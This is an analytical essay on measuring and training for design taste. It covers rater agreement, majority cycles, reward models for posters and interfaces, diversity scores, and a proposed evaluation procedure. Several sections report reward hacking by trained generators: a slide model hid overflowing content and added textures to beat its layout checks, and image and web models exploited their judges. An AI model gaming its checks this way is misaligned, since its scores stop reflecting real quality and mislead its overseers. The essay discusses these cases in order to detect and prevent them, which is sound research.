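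A pooled model can fail either because people differ or because it has not learned what most people prefer. The agreement rate makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a share $m$ of people choose the more popular screen in a pair. A perfect majority predictor, which always picks the more popular screen, is right about a random person with probability $m$. Two random people agree with probability

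$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

Averaged over all pairs, this equals 0.624. If every pair were equally contested, $m$ would have to be 0.749, and the predictor would be right 75% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on 24.8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be right 62% of the time. Any other pattern of disagreement would put its accuracy between these two figures. Across strong and weak choices combined, participants matched the panel's majority about 69.5% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

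| Method | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Pooled model, 2025 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 without examples, 2025 | 57.7% |
| Personal models, 2025 | 60.2% |
| Shared model without the person's data, 2026 | 61.1% |
| Same model after eight personal comparisons, 2026 | 62.1% |
| Perfect majority predictor | 62–75% |

A predictor that uses no information about the individual could therefore beat every model Peng and colleagues tried, though it might beat the best one only slightly. The pooled model's 57.5% mainly shows that it was bad at identifying the more popular screen. If 69.5% of people preferred the more popular screen in every pair, a model that identified that screen only 69% of the time would score 57.5%.

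The 2026 paper supports this reading. Its shared model looks up similar pairs that other participants have judged and averages their votes. It scored 61.1% on people whose choices it had never seen, slightly above the previous year's personal models. The two tests may have used different screens, and the second was perhaps a little easier, since the original UIClip scored 55.1% on the first and 56.5% on the second. Allowing for that, the 2026 shared model and the personal models were about equally good.

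Eight comparisons from the new person then raised the shared model's accuracy by 0.9 points. Peng and colleagues use these comparisons to give more weight to earlier participants who chose similarly. Their method picks each question that is expected to reveal the most about which participants the new person resembles. The gain is small, but eight answers provide very little information, so personal taste could still have a larger effect. A fairer test would measure how much the best shared model improves when given all 360 of a person's training comparisons.

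Peng and colleagues tried the method on 12 new users, who compared newly generated screens without knowing which method had chosen them. Screens chosen by the personalised model won 60% of their comparisons. Screens that GPT-5.2 chose from the same candidates, using each user's written description of their taste, won 51%. The result is encouraging for developers who want to choose among generated designs, but it does not show that personalisation caused the gain. No condition used the shared model without the eight answers, and that model supplied nearly all the accuracy in the earlier test.

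### Why rare cycles do not rule out factions

Zhu and colleagues base their case on the majority cycles in the table above. If five people ranked four images at random, about 21% of briefs, or 17 out of 80, would produce a cycle. They reason that factions with incompatible tastes would push the rate above this level and that a weak shared ordering would push it below. All nine criteria had fewer than 17 cycles, and for four of them the difference was larger than chance would explain. They conclude that the data rule out factions and that a developer would therefore gain nothing from fitting several reward functions.

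But two factions among five people can never produce a cycle if the members of each faction share a ranking. One faction must have at least three members, who win every vote, so the majority always follows their ranking. Suppose three designers rank posters A-C-B and the other two rank them B-C-A. The panel then prefers A to C, C to B and A to B, each by 3–2. By the reasoning in *TASTE*, this zero cycle rate would be the strongest possible evidence against factions, even though the two factions disagree about every pair.

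Random ranking is also a misleading baseline. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that, for three options and very large panels, random ranking produces more cycles than any other pattern of opinion, unless the population's own majorities form a cycle. They conjecture that the same holds for more options. Almost any structure in people's preferences, including most kinds of faction, will therefore lower the rate of cycles.

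The theorem does not cover panels of five, and Tsetlin and colleagues point out that for any fixed panel size, some populations produce more cycles than random ranking does. Factions can have this effect if there are at least three of them and their rankings rotate. If equal thirds of a population rank three posters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a random panel of five produces a cycle 37% of the time, compared with 7% under random ranking. The results in *TASTE* are evidence against that arrangement, but not against the more familiar case of two camps, such as people who like ornament and people who like plain designs.

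### Looking for the same dissenters

Following individual designers across comparisons would better test whether disagreement is random or comes from fixed factions. In *TASTE*, 46.6% of comparisons ended 3–2, which is about 224 of the 480 comparisons for each criterion. If disagreement were random and everyone were equally likely to dissent, each of the ten possible pairs of designers would be in the minority about 22 times. If there were two fixed factions, the same pair would be in the minority nearly every time. The data link each ranking to a designer, so these pairs can be counted, though the analysis would need to account for the six comparisons within a brief being related.

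Zhu and colleagues do report one sign of lasting differences. On every one of the five criteria in the Aesthetics group, the pair of designers who agreed least included the same person. In the Descriptions group, one designer was in the pair that agreed least on three of the four criteria. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers less weight in training or asking for a second round of judgements. The second round is the better choice because it could show whether a designer is careless or has a consistent minority taste.

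In their 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues had twenty participants rather than five, which allowed a stronger test. They scored the written explanations on four dimensions, then repeatedly split the screen descriptions into two halves and checked whether each person's scores were similar in both. The correlations were 0.92 for readability versus visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness. These two scores measure which idea a person writes about more, so they could reflect how people explain their choices as much as what they choose. The scores for imagery and for light or dark themes measure which option the person favoured, but they were less stable. Their correlations were 0.68 and 0.53, typically calculated from only 11 and 7 people respectively.

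These results suggest that individual tastes persist to some degree, but not that designers fall into distinct groups. Two participants who both liked imagery differed on whether readability or polish mattered more. Two others agreed on imagery and polish, but one wanted simple screens and the other wanted complete ones. Because preferences combine in so many ways, a model that gives each designer personal weights on shared features may describe designers better than one that sorts them into a few groups. Peng and colleagues say in *DesignPref* that a larger sample might reveal clusters of taste, such as a preference for minimalism.

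The evidence so far best fits a combination of a weak shared ordering and stable personal differences. The shared ordering explains how a model can predict a stranger's choices 61% of the time. The personal differences are probably real, but nobody has measured their size well. A developer can start with one model of the vote shares and keep rater identifiers, so that a later model can use personal differences if they turn out to be large enough.

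### How well existing models judge design

Zhu and colleagues measured how often nine existing models picked the image that most of the five designers preferred. Six were general models that can read images, with 3 to 33 billion active parameters, and three were scoring models made for AI-generated images. All nine scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, where guessing would score 50%. The best was HPSv2.1, whose training data included more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images. They tested no leading commercial models, so the results show only the limits of fairly small open models.

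The six general models did badly partly because their answers depended on the order of the images. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and gave half a point when a model's choice of image changed. The smallest Qwen model changed its choice on 77.5% of pairs because it picked the same position both times. It agreed with the designers on 63% of the remaining pairs, so its total score, including the half points, was 53%. The largest Qwen model changed its choice on only 46% of pairs, but it agreed with the designers on just 57% of the others, so its total was almost the same.

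The researchers then trained a small network on the designers' votes, using an existing model to turn the images and the brief into numbers. Networks that scored each image separately reached about 58% accuracy. A version that processed both images together reached 61.1%, but this figure may be slightly too high because it comes from the validation data that the researchers used to compare network designs.

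### What a human judge would score

For comparison with the 61.1%, *TASTE* gives a single designer's accuracy as 74.1%. The paper describes this figure as one rater's agreement with the majority of the other four, but its formula divides the number of votes on the larger side by five, so each rater's own vote counts toward the majority that the rater is supposed to predict.

The difference matters most for 3–2 splits. For each of the three designers in the majority, the other four are tied 2–2, and for each of the two in the minority, the other four favour the opposite image by 3–1. If a tie counts as half, a designer agrees with the other four with probability $\frac{3}{5} \times 0.5 = 0.3$, not 0.6.

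| Split | Share of pairs | Agreement, own vote included | Agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The corrected average is

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 \approx 0.60$$

Leaving out ties instead of counting them as half gives 64%. The correction is needed because the formula in *TASTE* would give five people flipping coins a human accuracy of about 69%, even though there is nothing to predict. Comparing each person with the other four gives exactly 50%.

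The paper's second ceiling, 76.7%, has a similar flaw. It assumes that a perfect model would correctly predict every 5–0 and 4–1 vote and half of the 3–2 votes. But some lopsided votes happen by chance, and no model can predict those. This ceiling would also be about 69% if all five voters flipped coins.

The trained network's target was the majority of all five designers, which is slightly easier to match than a majority of four. Based on the same split shares, a sixth designer would agree with the panel's majority about 61–62% of the time, assuming that all designers come from one population. The network's 61.1% is close to that figure, not 13 points below it. The existing models score about 7 to 12 points lower than a sixth designer would.

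A model that predicts popular opinion well should still be more accurate than a single designer at this task. Suppose 70% of all designers prefer image A to image B. Most members of a random panel of five will then favour A 84% of the time, so a model that always picks A will agree with the panel 84% of the time. A random designer will agree with it only 63% of the time, because 30% of designers prefer B. A model that only matches an individual designer therefore has a lot of room for improvement.

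The network's accuracy also suggests that it has much to learn about designers' shared preferences. It was right on 65% of unanimous pairs and 60% of both 4–1 and 3–2 pairs. A model that had learned those preferences should do much better on unanimous pairs. For example, if 60% of designers preferred the more popular image in every pair, a model that always chose that image would be right on 60% of 3–2 votes, 77% of 4–1 votes and 88% of unanimous votes. Zhu and colleagues note that the network matches a human on 3–2 pairs, but its weak results on unanimous pairs matter more to a developer, because those are the pairs on which designers most clearly share a view.

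## Training design models where quality cannot be checked

Training pushes a poster generator towards whatever the reward model scores highest. If the reward model only roughly captures designers' preferences, that can include posters no designer would choose. Programming largely avoids this problem. In the coding experiments of Puri and colleagues, unit tests defined which programs were correct, and a comparison of syntax trees defined which were distinct. Both checks ran automatically, and many different programs could pass.

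A developer can't check a poster by running it like a program, or by comparing its pixels with another poster's, because two posters can differ in most of their pixels while showing the same idea. Nor can a developer perfect one quality at a time and add up the results, because the qualities affect one another. A larger title is easier to read and makes it clearer where to look first, but it takes space from the picture and may turn a quiet mood into a loud one. Pale grey lettering on white might suit a string quartet's poster but be too faint to read.

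Design differs from text in how much of its quality can be checked. Tests can show that a program works, but not that another programmer will find it easy to read, and most requests for writing have no test at all. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern.net, criticizes preference datasets for predicting mass popularity and ignoring differences between readers. One of its proposed benchmarks uses Fermi problems, such as estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago, because they combine a checkable answer with many ways of reaching it. A concert poster also has a checkable part, such as the date, but that part is much smaller.

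### What makes a criterion checkable

A program can check text contrast by computing the contrast ratio from the text and background colours. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text at their middle level. "Good hierarchy" has no such definition, though a program can measure parts of it, such as whether headings are larger than the text below them.

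In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) train a small model to build web pages, and they include a signal in the reward only if it passes four tests. The signal must match expert preferences on at least 85% of pairs. When a program plants a fault in a page and then repairs it, the signal must fall and then recover on at least 90% of test pages. It may score a page built to exploit it above the experts' choice in at most 20% of cases. Its results must also agree across repeated runs at least 90% of the time. Seven of 16 measurements of the rendered page passed, as did six of ten qualities that AI judges scored.

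The 85% requirement excludes most matters of taste. If 85% of experts prefer the same page in every pair, two random experts agree $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of the time. When the reference is one expert's choice, a signal can reach 85% only if experts agree with each other at least that often. A panel's majority is easier to predict, so less agreement is needed when that is the reference. The designers in *DesignPref* and *TASTE* agreed on only 55–62% of pairs.

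Within these limits, the training worked fairly well. Experts who didn't know which model had made each page preferred the trained model's page to the untrained model's in 60% of comparisons. But the trained model's pages for different briefs were slightly more alike than the untrained model's, so it missed one of the project's success criteria, though it met all the others.

A trained critic can check for faults that are hard to define with rules. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) planted violations of 19 principles, including accessibility, deceptive design and visual hierarchy, in about 10,000 generated web pages and trained a model to find them. The model's F1 score, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 36% to 84%. Planted faults may be easier to find than the ones designers make by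 accident.

A model trained on programmed rules can also learn to get around them. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a slide generator on four checks: the slide's proportions, empty space, colliding elements and visual balance. The share of slides with the right proportions rose from 36% to 85%, and the average human rating rose from 3.31 to 3.56. But during training, the generator began hiding overflowing content instead of shortening it, and adding textured backgrounds so that empty areas no longer counted as empty. Penalizing these tricks made it abandon whole types of layout, so the researchers instead removed the hiding commands and blurred the textures before measuring each slide.

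The developer must also decide how to combine checks with judgements of taste. *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates teaching material, gives 60% of a slide's reward to an AI judge and 40% to rules, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A slide that scores 5 with the judge and 2 on the rules gets 3.8 overall, while one that scores 3.5 and 4 gets 3.7. *WebGen-R1* (2026) checks a website's structure first, and its AI judge scores the appearance only of sites that pass. Checking first is better for essential requirements, because a design that fails a check, for example by leaving out a date, can't make up for it by looking attractive.

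### What generators learn from visual judges

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on several existing rewards. A reward model fitted to human preferences (HPS) led to vivid, over-saturated pictures. A reward from an object detector led to plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. Every reward they tried also produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

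The judges mostly missed these faults. Given 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible distortions, HPS scored the clean image higher 53% of the time. A model that predicts aesthetic quality did so only 42% of the time, so it tended to score the distorted image higher. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then built a judge for distortions, using about 200 example images, and it chose correctly in 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the generator's benchmark score for realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the one for aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55.

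Despite this exploitation, all the trained generators scored higher for realism on the same benchmark than the untrained one, which scored 0.36. A judge can be good enough to improve a weak generator but unreliable for training it further once it has improved.

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem with web pages. A model trained on an AI judge of interactive pages raised its score by simplifying the visual design. The fix was to compare each page with a reference page from a more capable model and penalise it only where it looked worse. This guards against a decline in quality but also introduces the more capable model's design preferences.

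A developer can detect exploitation by keeping some human judgement out of the reward. Choubey and colleagues track a separate score from experts or from an AI judge that plays no part in training. If the reward from the training judges rises on one type of task while this score stays flat, they suspend that type of task until a person has reviewed it.

### A distribution over rubric scores

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a distributional reward model for images. Annotators score each image from 1 to 5, in half points, for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well it matches the prompt. A rubric, or written scoring guide, describes five levels for each quality, with 15 to 20 example images per level. Annotators then compare images made from the same prompt and adjust close scores by half a point.

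The large model, with 27 billion parameters, first reasons in words about an image and then assigns a probability to each score. Its training combines reinforcement learning with direct supervision. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its expected score for an image is close to the annotator's, and when the difference between its expected scores for two images is close to the annotated difference. Direct supervision raises the probability of the annotator's score and also corrects these differences. A small model with 9 billion parameters then learns to reproduce the large model's probabilities without the reasoning, so it outputs one token per score instead of about 750.

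When two test images had different human scores, the large model gave the better-rated image a higher expected score 89.6% of the time, and the small model did so 88.6% of the time. Without training, the rates were 74.4% and 65.6%. Jin and colleagues then trained an image generator on the small model's scores. Annotators compared its images with those of the original generator on 400 prompts. The share they judged better exceeded the share they judged worse by 41.3 percentage points, so the trained generator won between 41% and 71% of the comparisons, depending on the number of ties.

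This is a strong result for an image reward model, but the distribution doesn't describe how opinions vary across a population. Each training image normally has one final score, and Jin and colleagues say that the probabilities express the model's uncertainty between plausible scores. In principle, single scores from random people would be enough to learn the spread of opinion, but the researchers use training data only from annotators whose audited accuracy passes a threshold, which could exclude people with unusual tastes. The test set has several scores per image, and the researchers drop the highest and lowest before combining the rest.

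The reward also discourages the model from predicting divided opinion. Its reinforcement learning part depends on the absolute distance between the expected score and the annotator's. When opinion is split between two scores, this distance favours the majority's score, whereas the direct supervision favours the true split.

The generator trains only on expected scores, so the spread of the distribution has no effect on it. The distribution helps here by making the scores finer. Expected scores of 3.8 and 4.2 remain different, whereas a model that outputs whole-number scores would give 4 in both cases.

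The accuracy figures also can't be compared with agreement among designers. A detailed rubric with examples teaches annotators to judge alike, and two of the four qualities concern errors that people can often point to. A company may reasonably use such a rubric to teach one house standard, but to learn how its customers' tastes differ, it has to ask them without the rubric.

### Rewarding a set of images

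A reward for single images can't encourage variety, because a generator that repeats its best image gets the best score every time. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead scores whole sets of images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages and spread of these numbers in a generated set and a set of real images. A lower FID is better because it means the generated set is closer to the real one.

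An accurate FID normally takes about 50,000 images, and a single score for the whole set would not show which images improved it. Li and colleagues therefore keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones and recalculate the FID. They use the negative of the new FID as the reward for those 50 images. Every ten training steps, they regenerate the whole set.

This lowered the generator's FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same generator on a reward model that scores images one at a time raised the FID to 34.26, and the images lost their variety and acquired odd rainbow patterns. FID was used for both training and testing in the first result. But a similar distance based on a different neural network also fell, from 230 to 165, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting one network's weaknesses.

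The method preserves variety, but its target is a collection of existing images, not people's opinions. If 80% of published concert posters use photographs, the generator is rewarded for using photographs 80% of the time, even if most concert-goers would rather see illustrations. A developer could instead build the target set by asking randomly chosen people for their favourite poster for each of many concerts. The generator would learn the public's overall mix of preferred styles, but it could still get individual concerts wrong, for example by giving jazz posters the mix that people want for opera.

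### Finished but unoriginal designs

Two recent benchmarks suggest that generators now meet most explicit requirements and fall short mainly on originality and variety. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 403 briefs written from award-winning works, 100 of them posters. The briefs do not specify how the design should look. Six commercial image generators each made one design per brief. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored these designs and the award-winning works on five qualities without being told their source.

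| Difference from award-winning works, on a 100-point scale | 100 posters | 303 other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, best generator (ArtArk) | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Overall, the other five | −2.4 to −5.8 | −0.6 to −7.8 |
| Creative originality, all six | −5.8 to −15.7 | −4.4 to −15.0 |
| Visual organisation, all six | +5.8 to +12.8 | −6.4 to +1.5 |

These figures describe one model's judgement, with no human raters. The model rated every generator's posters as better organised than posters that a professional jury had selected, which suggests that it gives tidy layouts more weight than the jury did. ArtArk's lead is weak evidence because the team publishes the benchmark under the ArtArk name, and because the lead disappears if originality's share of the overall score rises from 30% to more than 43% for posters, or 36% for the other designs. The lower originality scores are more convincing because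 they apply to ArtArk too, although juries choose winners from many entries and each generator had only one attempt.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measures variety directly. Fifteen language models designed interfaces for 160 briefs, and human designers worked from the same briefs. Each brief came with yes-or-no criteria. For example, on a mortgage form with a price of \$420,000 and a down payment of \$84,000, any loan amount shown must be \$336,000. Every model met more than 90% of its criteria. The best met 99.2%, and the human designs met 98.0%.

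The models' designs varied much less than the human designs. On a scale where 0 means identical, designs by different models for the same brief differed by 0.59 on average, while human and model designs differed by 0.76. When the brief's industry changed but its purpose stayed the same, a model's two designs differed by 0.58 and the two human designs by 0.90. The human pairs may come from different designers, which would make the last comparison somewhat unfair to the models. The authors all work at Kombai, which sells AI design tools.

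However, difference alone is a poor goal. In an extended comparison with 18 more models, the model whose designs differed most from the others' (0.81) met only 74% of the criteria.

### Replacing the syntax check

Rusia and colleagues' similarity score could serve the same purpose for designs as the syntax tree does for programs. Software divides each page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table, and turns a picture of each segment into numbers. The researchers trained this step to ignore changes of wording, icons, spacing or colour theme and to detect when elements move, disappear or change order. The software then matches the segments of the two pages and averages their similarities, giving more weight to large and prominent segments. This structural comparison makes up 90% of the final score, and a comparison of the colour schemes makes up the rest.

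To test the similarity score, reviewers judged whether each of 100 pairs contained two distinct designs or a design and its rehash. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a random rehash pair scores higher than a random distinct pair 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the true AUC could plausibly be between about 0.77 and 0.93.

People also seem to agree more about similarity than about quality. In a separate test, reviewers saw two pairs of designs and chose the pair that was more alike. Leaving out ties, two reviewers made the same choice 85% of the time. Distinctness may therefore be closer to a checkable criterion than taste is. The best AI judge matched the reviewers slightly more often than the similarity score did (88.5% against 82.5%). But when the researchers changed a design step by step, the judge moved in the right direction in 15 of 18 series of edits,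 compared with all 18 for the similarity score.

In Puri and colleagues' training, a response that repeats an answer gets no reward. A developer could apply the same rule to any two designs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but an AUC of 0.85 is low for such a strict rule. If the scores for rehashes and distinct pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of rehashes also rejects 43% of distinct pairs. A list of three designs contains three pairs, so if the errors were independent, only about 19% of fully varied lists would pass. With a threshold that catches 70% of rehashes, about 57% of those lists would pass. A penalty that increases with similarity would waste less of the training signal.

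Computing the score also requires the structure of a web page, which a flat picture lacks. For posters, a developer would need layered files and new examples of which changes matter. For instance, replacing a photograph with lettering probably makes a new design, while moving the date does not. The generator might also learn to rearrange elements just enough to lower the similarity score, so people would have to keep checking pairs of designs.

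### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, but the combination is new and the thresholds are based on judgement. The example is a studio that wants three different posters for every concert, with a prediction of how many concert-goers would choose each.

The studio starts with the constraints. Its generator writes layered files, so a program can read the text and colours. Every poster must show the performers, date and place exactly as the brief gives them, at a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 and a size that people can read from the expected distance. Decorative lettering is exempt because it may be unreadable on purpose. Before relying on a check, the studio compares it with designers' verdicts on 200 posters, half of them with planted faults. A check needs at least 85% agreement to serve as a constraint. Near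 that level, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

Three hundred concert-goers then each see 40 sets of six posters that meet the constraints and choose a favourite from each set, which gives 12,000 choices. The studio varies the styles, records who made each choice, and repeats five sets per person to measure inconsistency. It then fits several weighted reward functions, each representing a share of the public. As a baseline, it fits one ordinary score per poster and recalibrates it on the same choices. The single score will tend to overstate the combined share of choices that go to near-identical posters.

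For a new brief, the generator makes 30 candidates. A program scores every possible list $S$ of three, or 4,060 lists if all the candidates meet the constraints:

$$R(S) = G(S)\, D(S)\, W(S)$$

$G$ is 1 if all three posters meet the constraints and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the chance that people would call all three distinct, estimated from the similarity score and a sample of labelled pairs. $W$ is the predicted share of people who would choose one of these three posters when shown them alongside three ordinary ones from the same generator.

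The predicted shares come from the vote model and are not rewarded separately. Adding the Brier score from multi-answer reinforcement learning would favour lists where one poster gets most of the votes. Suppose 60% of people choose from the new list. With accurate probabilities, the reward is 0.52 if they all choose the same poster but only 0.44 if they divide equally between the three, although the evenly divided list offers more people a real choice.

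The studio should first use $R$ only to select from the candidates. Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so errors in the reward can do less damage. If the selected lists pass the tests below, the studio can train the generator on $R$. Every 500 updates, it collects 500 new human choices, 25 for each of 20 briefs. It stops training if $W$ has risen at two checks in a row but the share of people choosing the new posters has not.

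The final test uses 100 new briefs and 1,000 people who took no part earlier. Each person makes one choice for each of ten briefs. Half of the people choose among the three new posters, which tests the predicted shares. The other half choose among those three and three ordinary posters, which tests whether the new list is better. Each task gets 50 choices per brief. At 30 seconds a choice, the whole test takes participants about 83 hours in total.

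| Test | Sample | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 300 posters, two designers each | More than 3 posters with a fault in essential text |
| Distinctness | 300 pairs, three reviewers each | Most reviewers call more than 10% of pairs rehashes |
| Predicted shares | 5,000 choices among three | Brier score not clearly better than the recalibrated single score's |
| Value of the list | 5,000 choices among six | New posters get less than 55% of choices |

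"Clearly better" means that the 95% interval for the difference in Brier scores excludes zero. The studio should calculate this interval by resampling whole briefs and whole people, because choices made by the same person or for the same brief are not independent. If the two lists were equally good, the new posters would get 50% of the choices, so 55% is a modest target.

If only the predicted shares fail the test, the studio can still offer the three posters, but without percentages. If only distinctness fails, the similarity score needs more labelled pairs. If the new posters get less than 55% of the choices, the gain is too small to justify the extra work, and the studio should keep the ordinary generator. The studio should also repeat the whole test, with new briefs and new people, after any reinforcement learning.
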